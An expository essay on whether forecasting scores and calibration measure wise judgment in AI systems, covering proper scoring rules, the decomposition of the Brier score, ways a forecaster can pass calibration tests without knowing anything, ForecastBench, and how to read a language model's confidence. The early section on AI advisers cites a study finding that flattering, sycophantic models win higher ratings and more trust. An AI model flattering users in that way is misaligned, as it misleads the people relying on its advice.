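# Forecasting accuracy and calibration as measures of wise judgment in AI

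## The proposal to measure judgment by prediction

A forecast assigns a probability to a stated event before anyone knows whether it will happen. Researchers have used forecasts to test artificial intelligence, and some propose using a system's forecasting record to measure its judgment, meaning how far people should rely on it when nobody can look up the answer. An advantage of this measure is that forecasts can be scored against what happened, without human raters. But good judgment seems to require much more than assigning the right probabilities to events.

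A forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community asked whether North Korea would launch a new multi-stage missile before 10 May 2014. Suppose a volunteer thinks a launch is unlikely but far from impossible. Her degree of belief is her *credence*, usually written as a number between 0 and 1, and it might be 0.2. When she submits "20 percent", she makes a *forecast*. Her forecast can differ from her credence, since she is free to report a number she does not believe. The question *resolves* when its answer becomes known under rules that the organisers fixed in advance, such as rules about which missiles count as new or whose report of a launch settles the matter. Her forecast is then judged against the outcome, however good her reasons sounded.

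### From credentials to track records

The psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in scoring predictions through work on preventing nuclear war. In 1984 he served on a US National Research Council committee that was meant to apply the social sciences to that problem. According to a 2022 profile by the journalist Alyson Krueger, the members realised that they had no way to measure how close the world was to an event that had not happened and might never happen. Politicians and commentators made confident assertions anyway. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes that Tetlock wondered what it meant to call highly credentialed analysts experts if they disagreed so deeply about the course of the cold war.

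Tetlock decided to collect predictions and wait to see whether they came true. To score them, he had to avoid the vague wording people usually use. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, so hardly any outcome refutes it. A forecaster can also defend a failed prediction by saying that the event almost happened or is merely late. A numerical probability with a deadline rules out most of these defenses. Over roughly twenty years, Tetlock gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists, and in 2005 he published the results as *Expert Political Judgment*. The specialists were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Tetlock and colleagues qualify that finding by noting that the study gave participants little reason to do their best, because it promised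 anonymity and had no public winners or losers.

From 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a contest in which five research teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on more than 200 questions. IARPA ranked them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded 0 or 1. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Its best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50/50 for 86.2 percent of all daily forecasts. Each year the project also named its top 2 percent of forecasters superforecasters. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back toward the average the following year, but they didn't. The project had put them together in elite teams, which may have helped, but the result is still good evidence that the scores reflect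 skill.

It is less clear whether that skill is judgment, despite the project's name. The intelligence community chose the questions and made the decisions, so the volunteers never had to work out what was worth asking or what to do about the answers.

### Why the idea appeals for AI

People's opinions of an AI adviser's advice are a shaky guide to its quality, though asking for them is an obvious way to assess it. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the responses of a flattering, agreeable model about 9 percent higher in quality than those of a model that did not flatter them, and they placed more trust in both its competence and its integrity. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared advice about a charity from a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) with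 advice from a human. Participants rated the model's advice 3.72 for quality and the human's 2.63, and found the model much more convincing. Yet neither kind of advice changed what people did when their choice carried real incentives. People can therefore rate advice highly without acting on it, although this does not make the model's advice bad.

The difficulty is greater with wisdom. Leong observes in *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* that people disagree sharply about what wisdom is, and that assessing it typically requires looking at many kinds of situations over long periods. The wording of a question about what would be wise is also likely to reveal the asker's views, which a sycophantic model can repeat.

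Forecasts are scored against what happens, so a forecaster cannot improve its score through flattery. A language model also cannot have memorised the outcome of an event that has not happened yet, whereas the answers to many older tests have ended up in the text that models learn from. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduces a running set of live questions called Prophet Arena, recommends forecasting as a "contamination-free setting" for this reason.

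Lukas Finnveden makes a broader argument in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. He distinguishes AI's usefulness for understanding the world, as in forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, from its usefulness for building technology, as in coding, biological research and robotics. Feedback is typically better in building, where people can check whether a program runs, for example. Understanding relies on messy evidence from many fields and is subject to political bias. Finnveden suspects, without being confident, that understanding should advance ahead of building, because it could help people avoid accidents with new technologies and misuse of them. One way to get better feedback on understanding is to have models forecast data they have not seen and then work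 to improve the results.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden return to this point in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026). They argue that to make a tool very good, developers need some signal of what "good" means. Coding agents are good partly because such a signal exists for coding, and one exists for forecasting too. Conceptual clarification lacks one because people are poor at telling on the spot whether an explanation has clarified anything or merely feels satisfying, so a training process that rewards what they find helpful could end up producing persuasion. This is a strong reason to value forecasting scores, but also to treat them with care. Forecasting is the only one of Finnveden's four examples of understanding with a ready-made score, and progress in it may not lead to progress in the other three, which are policy, strategy and philosophy.

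In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at the company FutureSearch go further, calling forecasting a "robust and ungameable measure of general intelligence". They had AI agents write 1,499 questions about real events and found that stronger models forecast them better, as one would expect if the claim were true. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.134, OpenAI's GPT-5 0.149 and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. But the questions came from 14,073 candidates, and one of the filters kept only those on which more research and better judgment should improve the forecast. A test with that filter will tend to rank able systems above weak ones, so the result is much weaker evidence that forecasting as such measures general intelligence.

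Another limit of scoring forecasts against reality is that each question yields only one outcome. Bosse and colleagues explain that it therefore takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated forecast of 70 percent from a poor one of 60 percent. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, about 70 percent of the events she gives a 70 percent chance happen. In early 2022 superforecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine below one half. Russia invaded, but that alone does not show that their probability was unreasonable. An objective score can therefore assess a long record of forecasts, but not a single piece of advice that someone is about to act on.

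### A strong claim and a weak one

People who recommend forecasting as a measure of judgment may be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that forecasting skill is a partial but objective sign of good judgment. Benjamin Todd, whose definition appears in *Collection of definitions of good judgement*, believes something close to this. He defines judgment roughly as "the ability to weigh complex information and reach calibrated conclusions" and considers forecasting very closely related. He says judgment also includes picking the right questions, which forecasting does not cover, but he thinks the two overlap enough that getting better at forecasting will probably improve a person's judgment.

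The strong claim is that good judgment, apart from core values, is prediction. It came up when effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) were debating definitions like Todd's. One participant challenged the others to name a part of judgment that was neither a core value nor prediction in a broad sense.

1. Actions are good or bad only because of their consequences.
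2. A person's core values settle which consequences are better than which.
3. Given those values, and other things equal, a person chooses better the better she predicts what each action would bring about.
4. The other skills that people count as judgment, such as picking the right question or deciding which errors to risk, are predictions too: about what an answer would be worth, or how badly a mistake could end.
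5. So, apart from core values, good judgment is skill at prediction.

The best specialised AI systems now score 68.8 on a public index where superforecasters score 68.9, according to Harford, though the two groups answered different questions. If the strong claim holds and the comparison is fair, those systems already judge about as well as superforecasters in everything except values, but if only the weak claim holds, the scores show only that the systems have done very well on one test.

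The argument has a gap after its third premise. Even if prediction improves choice, other things equal, it doesn't follow that nothing else does. For instance, somebody has to think of the options, and a compromise that nobody thinks of never gets a probability. The fourth premise tries to close this gap by counting each rival skill as a further kind of prediction. Perhaps the word can be stretched that far, but then it no longer means what tournaments score. The participant who made the argument partly admits this: a decision-maker wants to know the difference between the action she took and the best alternative, and nobody can calibrate on that as they can on yes-or-no questions, because the alternative never happens. So even accepting the strong claim as philosophy doesn't justify treating a tournament score as a score for judgment.

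Much of the disagreement is about how much the word "judgment" covers. When Linch (2020) asked the same community *How can good generalist judgment be differentiated from skill at forecasting?*, one respondent guessed that forecasting made up perhaps 1 percent of good judgment and listed some forty other ingredients. Linch replied that a good forecaster needs many of these anyway, including knowing whom to trust, allowing for unknown unknowns and understanding statistics.

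### What practical wisdom contains

Philosophers have long called the larger ability *practical wisdom*, the ability to judge well what to do, including what matters, what to ask and how to act without enough knowledge. Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, describes it as deliberating well about what makes for a good life in general, as opposed to health or strength in particular. It requires experience of particular cases: someone who knows that light meats are digestible, but not which meats are light, is less use to a patient than someone who knows that chicken is wholesome. Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, and calls cleverness in pursuit of a bad end "mere smartness". He rejects the first premise of the strong argument because he holds that good action is itself an end. He also denies that someone who reaches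 the right result by false reasoning has deliberated well, which is a difficulty for any measure based only on results.

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi, Grossmann and colleagues, 2024) holds that wisdom is for *intractable* problems, those that analytic techniques cannot solve. A problem may be intractable because the values at stake share no common scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, because the situation lies far outside experience, or because working out the best answer would take more computing power than anyone has. People handle such problems using rules of thumb, stories and formal tools. These often conflict, so a wise person must also manage them by noticing what she does not know, seeking other perspectives, and checking whether her usual advice still makes sense.

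Their examples show how much of wise judgment prediction can account for. Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost and asks what could have caused it, which is close to what good forecasters do. Daphne, a leading cardiologist, defers to a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. One could describe that as predicting who is more likely to be right. Willa's children are fighting over money, and she persuades them to put their relationship first. She surely predicts something about where the quarrel will lead, but the weight she gives to the relationship is not a forecast, and setting it aside as a "core value" leaves out most of what made her advice wise.

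Johnson and colleagues accept that calibration is far easier to test than wisdom. They object that calibration tests usually come from well-defined laboratory tasks and miss the richness of everyday problems, and they want evaluators to examine the reasoning as well as the outcome. They propose giving AI systems detailed dilemmas and having human experts, or other models, grade the answers. This would cover more of wisdom, but it would bring back the raters whom forecasting was meant to replace.

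Linch offers a simpler division, between forming good models of the world and making good decisions with them. Forecasting bears directly only on the first, and only partly, since a forecaster could have the world's lowest Brier score on something useless. Krueger reports that on 17 March 2020, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project had a median forecast of roughly 2.5 million Covid-19 deaths worldwide by the end of March 2021. The count came to 2,818,245. The forecast was impressive and the question mattered, but the answer did not settle which businesses to close, for how long or at whose expense.

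An official who has to advise her government about the North Korean missile would need several abilities that a test should measure separately. She needs *calibrated belief*, which a tournament scores fairly directly by checking whether about one in five of the events she gives a 20 percent chance happen. She needs skill in the *choice of question*, because the launch date may matter less than whether the missile can carry a warhead. If she recommends sanctions, she needs *foresight about her own actions*, and a prediction of what sanctions would do is harder to check than a prediction of a launch she has no part in. Her advice also requires a *weighing of values*, such as a lower risk of war against hardship for ordinary North Koreans, and no later event can show whether she weighed them correctly. She needs *awareness of her influence*, since her forecast may leak and change what either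 government does. Finally, her *conduct under ignorance* matters, because she may find no defensible probability for what she most wants to know, how near the two countries are to nuclear war, and will still have to recommend something, much as the committee of 1984 did.

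## How forecasts are scored and what calibration leaves out

The official could pass a test of calibration while knowing almost nothing, even though calibrated belief seems the easiest to test of the abilities she needs. If roughly a fifth of the events in a tournament happen, she can pass by answering "20 percent" to every question. A useful score must also give credit for telling the events that will happen from those that won't, and it should give her no reason to report a number she doesn't believe.

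### Scores that reward honesty

Written as a formula, with f for the forecast and o for the outcome (1 or 0), the Brier score over N forecasts is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A forecast of 20 percent for the North Korean missile therefore costs 0.04 if there is no launch and 0.64 if there is one. The logarithmic score, or log score, depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

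log score = −ln(f) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − f) if it does not

Under the log score, the same forecast receives 0.22 if there is no launch and 1.61 if there is one. Lower is better on both the log and Brier scores. Among public forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

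Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she really believes. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report gives her a worse one. Suppose her credence is p and she reports q. Under the Brier score she expects to lose

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

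The derivative of this with respect to q is 2(q − p). It is negative while q is below p and positive once q is above it, so the expected loss is smallest at q = p. The expression can also be rearranged as p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which shows the price of misreporting: the square of the distance between what she says and what she believes. Under the log score she expects to lose

−p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

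with derivative (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). This has the same sign as q − p, so again she does best by reporting p.

A rule that scores the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, is not proper. The expected loss is p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q, so it is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1. With a credence of 0.2, the volunteer expects to lose 0.32 if she honestly says 20 percent and only 0.2 if she says 0. Under this rule, forecasters would round nearly everything to 0 or 100 percent.

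The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) connect honesty with accuracy. If p is the forecaster's own credence, the algebra above gives her a reason to report it honestly. If p is the true chance of the event, the same algebra implies that a forecaster whose credence is p will, in the long run, outscore anyone with a different credence.

Two proper scores can rank forecasters differently. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the example of an imaginary football match in which Brazil beats Ghana. One forecaster gave 50 percent to a Brazilian win, 30 to a draw and 20 to a loss, while another gave 55, 45 and 0. The first does better on a three-outcome version of the Brier score (0.19 against 0.20, where lower is better), because she spread the rest of her probability more evenly. The second does better on the log score (0.60 against 0.69, where lower is again better), because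 he gave more probability to the actual result. A forecaster who was certain of a draw would get the worst possible Brier score, 1, but an infinite log score, which no number of later successes could offset. How heavily a score should penalise misplaced certainty depends on how people use the forecasts, since a proper score amounts to an average of losses over many possible decisions. Both scores also require exact probabilities, and it is much harder to devise a proper score for a forecaster who gives only a range.

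### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose three of ten events happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 30 percent chance. Forecaster B gives a 60 percent chance to five of the events, three of which happen, and a 0 percent chance to the other five, none of which happen. Forecaster C divides the events the same way as B, but gives the first five a 90 percent chance and the rest a 10 percent chance.

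A and B are both perfectly calibrated. Of the events A called 30 percent likely, 30 percent happened. Of those B called 60 percent likely, 60 percent happened, and none of those B ruled out did. C is badly calibrated, because only 60 percent of the events it called 90 percent likely happened. Yet C has a better Brier score than A. The scores are 0.21 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.17 for C, where lower is better. The order is the same for the log scores, which are 0.61, 0.34 and 0.54.

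In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that explains such results:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To apply it, one groups the events that received the same forecast. *Calibration error* is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and the frequency with which its events happened. *Discrimination* is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, which is the frequency across all the events. It is large when a forecaster gives high probabilities to events that mostly happen and low probabilities to events that mostly don't. *Uncertainty* is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster who answers the same questions.

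| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives these terms by comparing three sets of forecasts: those the forecaster issued, the same forecasts after recalibration, and a constant forecast of the base rate. In the example, C's forecasts are the issued set, B's are C's after recalibration (60 replaces 90 and 0 replaces 10), and A's are the constant base rate. C's calibration error is therefore C's score minus B's, 0.17 − 0.12 = 0.05. The discrimination that B and C share is A's score minus B's, 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that other proper scores divide in a similar way.

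C's fault is much easier to repair than A's. Zhu and Ebert, who write about checking weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can always fix calibration but cannot improve discrimination. Anyone with C's record can learn to read "90 percent" as 60, but nothing in A's record separates one event from another. The correction can also be made while results are still coming in. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, prove that it is enough to replace each forecast with the frequency of events on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave that number. In the long run this lowers the Brier score by as much as the calibration error, whatever the events turn out to be. They conclude that experts should be tested "by the Brier score and not by calibration alone". Still, someone who hears C's 90 percent without knowing C's record will be far too confident.

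Murphy's terms are harder to interpret when the questions have little in common. Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the formula suits a long series of similar questions, such as whether it will rain each day. In a tournament that mixes elections, epidemics and stock prices, it is often arbitrary which answer counts as the event happening, because the same question can be worded as whether a minister will resign or whether she will stay.

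This choice can make a perfectly calibrated forecaster such as A look poorly calibrated. Suppose the organisers had worded the first five of the ten questions the other way round. A, whose opinions are unchanged, now says 70 percent for those five, of which two come true, and 30 percent for the rest, of which none do. A's Brier score is still 0.21, but it is now the sum of a calibration error of 0.09 and uncertainty of 0.16, minus discrimination of 0.04. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging the terms over the many possible ways of labelling the answers. They also warn that the method usually requires rounding forecasts into groups, and that it gives biased estimates of the long-run values. The total score is therefore more trustworthy than its parts, and it is worth checking how the analyst grouped and worded a mixed set of questions before accepting a claim that a forecaster is "well calibrated"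 on them.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

Forecaster A had to know the base rate, but a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even that. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who picks the outcomes and may try to make the forecaster do badly.

If a forecaster follows a fixed method, an adversary who knows the method and controls the weather can make it rain exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50 percent. Every day with a low forecast is then wet and every day with a high one is dry, so the forecasts can never match the observed frequencies. But if the forecaster picks her number partly at random, the adversary can know her method and still not know today's forecast. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes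 to the observed frequencies, on any sequence of outcomes.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of the work that followed, gives a short proof. Suppose first that Nature has to reveal its strategy, including the probabilities it will use to pick each day's weather. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and state it, rounded to, say, the nearest percentage point. Over a long run her calibration error will be tiny, whatever strategy Nature chooses. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that, in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who may randomise does no worse by committing to a strategy before the opponent does. So some randomised method must keep the calibration error just as small when the forecaster commits first, without knowing Nature's strategy. That method needs only the record of past forecasts and outcomes.

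Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that these methods' calibration error shrinks in general no faster than one over the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving it takes at least about four times as many forecasts. The method also does not improve discrimination. If it rains every other day, someone who always says 50 percent is calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, while someone who has noticed the pattern can score 0.

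Stricter checks don't catch the ignorant forecaster either, according to the 2011 survey. An examiner might require the forecasts to match the frequencies on even and odd days separately, or on days that follow two dry ones. The survey reports that Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that a forecaster without knowledge can eventually satisfy, at the same time, every check that a computer program could carry out.

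In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result about any test that ends in a pass or fail after a finite number of forecasts and is fair to real experts. Fair means that someone who states the true probabilities passes with a chance of at least, say, 95 percent, whatever process generates the outcomes. Sandroni showed that a forecaster who knows only the test can pass with at least the same chance, whatever happens, by randomising their forecasts. The reason is easiest to see in a test that lasts one day, which can hardly fail anybody because almost any forecast might have been correct.

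*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives an example of how easily a forecaster can pass a test without expertise. Suppose she passes if the outcomes that occur were more probable under her forecasts than under a benchmark, and the benchmark gives rain a 50 percent chance on each of ten days. There are 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days. The forecaster picks one at random, declares it impossible and spreads its probability evenly over the others, which makes each of them about a tenth of a percent more likely than under the benchmark. She passes unless the sequence she ruled out occurs, so her chance of passing is 1,023 in 1,024. Requiring her to beat the benchmark by a large margin would defeat this strategy, but it would also fail a real expert whenever the true probabilities were close to the benchmark's.

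Restoring a meaningful test therefore means giving up one of its attractive features, and the literature offers several ways to do so.

- *Assume something about the world.* Pomatto asks which assumptions are enough. Suppose everyone accepts that the chance of rain is the same every day and independent of the weather before, but only an expert knows what it is. The examiner can then compare a forecaster with an imaginary observer who starts out ignorant and learns from the data. A real expert beats this observer by a growing margin. An impostor has to commit to one number at the start, and however she picks it, there are true values that will almost certainly expose her. In general, Pomatto shows, a test exists exactly when some such observer's predictions differ sharply from those of every process that the assumptions allow.
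- *Ask about things that did not happen.* Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, show that tests which ignorant forecasters cannot pass do exist, but that they must use predictions that depend on data not yet observed. It is not enough to collect tomorrow's probability each day. The examiner also has to know what the forecaster would say if the next month went differently. Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test of this sort in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). Developers could question an AI system about invented histories far more easily than they could question a person, though the 2011 survey warns that such tests may take an extremely long time to reject an impostor.
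- *Limit computing power.* The survey also describes a quick test, by Fortnow and Vohra, that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if she could factor large numbers efficiently, which is widely believed to be infeasible. The impossibility theorem promises that a strategy for cheating exists, but not that anyone could carry it out.
- *Compare several forecasters.* If one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can find out which. If neither does, both may pass.

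The theorems undermine the inference from "this system is calibrated" to "this system understands the subject", but not the rankings in forecasting tournaments, because tournaments mostly compare forecasters using proper scores. Foster and Vohra add that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot show that a single forecaster has the right probabilities. The best attainable score depends on how unpredictable the events are, which the examiner usually doesn't know.

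### Hard questions, baselines and the index

Nobody can expect a Brier score better than 0.25 on fair coin tosses. When only one event in a hundred happens, a forecaster who says "1 percent" every time scores about 0.01. That is far better than B's 0.12, though B knew something about the individual events and this forecaster does not. Raw scores can therefore rank forecasters fairly only if they answered the same questions. Harford contrasts two questions that plainly differ in difficulty: whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month, and whether Vladimir Putin will still be president of Russia at the end of 2030.

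The timing of a forecast also affects its score, because most questions get easier as the deadline approaches. In the IARPA tournament, the teams updated their forecasts every day. Merkle and Hartman describe how the organisers averaged each question's daily Brier scores and then averaged across questions, so that a question open for months counted no more than one open for a week.

A *skill score* deals with difficulty by comparing the forecaster with a baseline on the same questions:

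skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A skill score of 0 means the forecasts were no better than the baseline, and 1 means they were perfect, so the score means little unless the reader knows the baseline. If the baseline is always to forecast the base rate, A scores 0, C scores 0.19 and B scores 0.43. If the baseline is always to forecast 50 percent, A rises to 0.16, C to 0.32 and B to 0.52, and A appears to have some skill. Knowing that such events are uncommon is worth something, and the base rate is a demanding standard because, for these ten events, it is known only afterwards.

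ForecastBench, the benchmark behind the public index that Harford cites, compares AI systems with people on questions about future events. It is run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports an early set of results as shares of the possible improvement over always forecasting 50 percent. Superforecasters achieved 68 percent of that improvement, with a Brier score of 0.081, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 achieved 60 percent, with a score of 0.101.

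Those scores are already corrected for question difficulty, because the participants answered different questions. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and the correction measures their difficulty by the size of the market's error. The other half come from data series such as share prices and inflation rates. For these, a statistical model estimates every question's difficulty and every forecaster's ability together, which works only if enough forecasters answered some of the same questions. That overlap is the weak point, since Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common. The comparison between them therefore depends entirely on other models that answered some questions from each set.

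In 2026 ForecastBench began to report its results on a new scale:

index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On the index, perfect foresight scores 100, always saying 50 percent scores 50, and complete certainty in the wrong answer every time scores 0. An index of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, since 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 and 0.311² ≈ 0.097. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, suggest picturing a forecaster who gives 68.9 percent to everything that happens and 31.1 percent to everything that doesn't. They caution that the index is not the percentage of questions answered correctly. Someone who said 51 percent for every event that happened and 49 percent for every event that didn't would be on the right side of 50 percent every time but score 51.

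On this scale A scores 54, C 59 and B 65, while a forecaster who assigns a 1 percent chance to each of a hundred rare events scores 90. Easy questions can therefore still inflate the index, and its meaning depends on the difficulty correction applied beforehand. The square root also makes the same improvement in Brier score worth more points near the top of the scale. Improving from 0.25 to 0.24 adds one point, and improving from 0.05 to 0.04 adds more than two.

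Taking the square root also means that the index is not strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues first announced that it was, then corrected themselves in March 2026 after readers objected. For a single question, the index is the distance between forecast and outcome, reversed so that higher is better, and it therefore rewards forecasts of 0 or 100 percent. This incentive shrinks as the number of questions grows. With ten independent questions, each with a true chance of 70 percent, the best forecast to report is already very close to 70 percent. ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions and takes the square root only after averaging, so it ranks models in the same order as the Brier score.

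Scores in the middle of the scale can mislead more seriously. On questions from prediction platforms, which make up half of the benchmark, participants in ForecastBench's main tournament see a recent market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that a forecaster who repeated that price would have scored 70.9 on these questions in August 2026. A system that scored 65 on them would have done better by copying the price.

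Dominus also found that the index can change when no forecast has. The superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024, and their margin over the market has stayed the same since. But their published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the pool of questions had become harder. ForecastBench converts the margin into an index using the market's average error on the whole pool. Dominus recommends quoting the margin itself, which doesn't shift when the pool changes.

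## Reading a language model's confidence from its tokens, its words and its choices

Organisers of a forecasting tournament score the one number each person submits, but a tester can measure a language model's confidence in several ways. The *token probability* is the probability that the model's output layer gives to the text of an answer. *Stated confidence* is what the model writes, in figures or words, when asked how confident it is. A tester can also infer confidence from behaviour, such as whether the model answers or declines, takes a bet, searches further or asks for help. These measures often give different results, so calling a model "well calibrated" means little unless the reader knows which one the tester scored.

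### One question, several answers

SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models, asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The answer is the engineer Michio Sugeno. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

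P(answer) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × …

Suppose an imaginary model starts with "Michio" with probability 0.35 and, having written that, continues with "Sugeno" with probability 0.8. The answer "Michio Sugeno" then has a probability of 0.28. The model could also have written something else:

| Text of the answer | Probability | Person named |
|---|---|---|
| John Hopfield | 0.33 | Hopfield |
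| Michio Sugeno | 0.28 | Sugeno |
| Sugeno | 0.18 | Sugeno |
| It was Michio Sugeno | 0.14 | Sugeno |
| Michio Kaku | 0.07 | Kaku |

The model puts 60 percent of its probability on Sugeno, but splits it across three phrasings, so the most probable single text is "John Hopfield". A token probability therefore reflects the choice of wording as well as anything resembling a belief. Longer answers make this worse because they can be phrased in more ways, which leaves each phrasing a smaller share of the probability.

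One remedy is to ask the same question many times and group the answers by meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) draw 50 answers to each question and, for most kinds of question, use a second language model to group them, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. In the example, about 30 of the 50 answers would name Sugeno, though with so few samples the estimate could easily be off by seven percentage points.

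*Semantic entropy*, a measure that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses the same grouping to summarise how widely the answers are spread:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(meaning) × ln P(meaning)

The entropy is 0 when every answer means the same thing, and 0.86 for the imaginary model. If the answers aren't grouped by meaning, the same formula gives 1.49. The difference is due only to uncertainty about phrasing.

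If someone now asks the model how sure it is that Sugeno won, it might write "90 percent". It produces that number by predicting tokens, like any other text, and nothing forces it to match the 60 percent. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that neither ordinary training on text nor training on people's preferences requires a stated probability to match how often the answer is right.

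The tester can infer the model's confidence from its choices by offering one point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a loss of three points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.75, the *decision threshold*. If the model declines, its choice fits the 60 percent from its samples but contradicts the 90 percent it wrote. One refusal suggests only that the model's confidence is below 0.75, and only if the model is trying to maximise its score. The tester would have to vary the penalty to get a narrower estimate.

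Agreement across samples can also misrepresent a model's confidence, because the model may not give answers in proportion to its credences. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) told models to choose between two actions with given probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, allowed to reason first, chose the likelier action in all 3,840 of their replies. Anyone who inferred the models' credences from these samples would have concluded that both models were certain.

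### What post-training does to calibration

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the wording problem by giving each possible answer a letter and reading the probability of the letter. In this format their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, and larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", calibration became much worse, because the model chose that option too rarely. The earlier results showed that the model could compare listed answers, which is easier than judging whether any of them is right.

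For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50 percent. With twenty examples they became reasonably calibrated, and on short-answer questions, showing the model several of its own attempts also helped. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, using labels based on how many of 30 sampled answers to each trivia question were correct. The largest model predicted this well on new trivia questions, with a Brier score of 0.151, but the ability did not carry over reliably to other kinds of task. On a test of completing stories, its predictions scored 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50 percent. Training on story completion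 as well brought this down to 0.108.

These were mostly tests of *base models*, which have only learned to predict text. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through *post-training*, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots calibration before and after this step, on part of a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The base model's confidence closely matches its accuracy, but the match is clearly worse after post-training.

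The miscalibration that comes with post-training is sometimes easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that one of their post-trained assistants looked badly miscalibrated, but that the same single adjustment largely fixed this on three different tests. They raised the *temperature* to 2.5, which means dividing the model's internal scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities. In a choice between two answers, this changes 99 percent to about 86 percent without changing the order of the answers. A post-trained model also need not be badly calibrated in absolute terms. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 0.96 on medical licensing questions, it was right 93 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 55 percent of the time at a similar probability.

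Token probabilities can also be so extreme that they carry little information. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave its answer a raw probability of 1.0 on 22.7 percent of the questions in the 57-subject test, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini did so on 45.7 percent.

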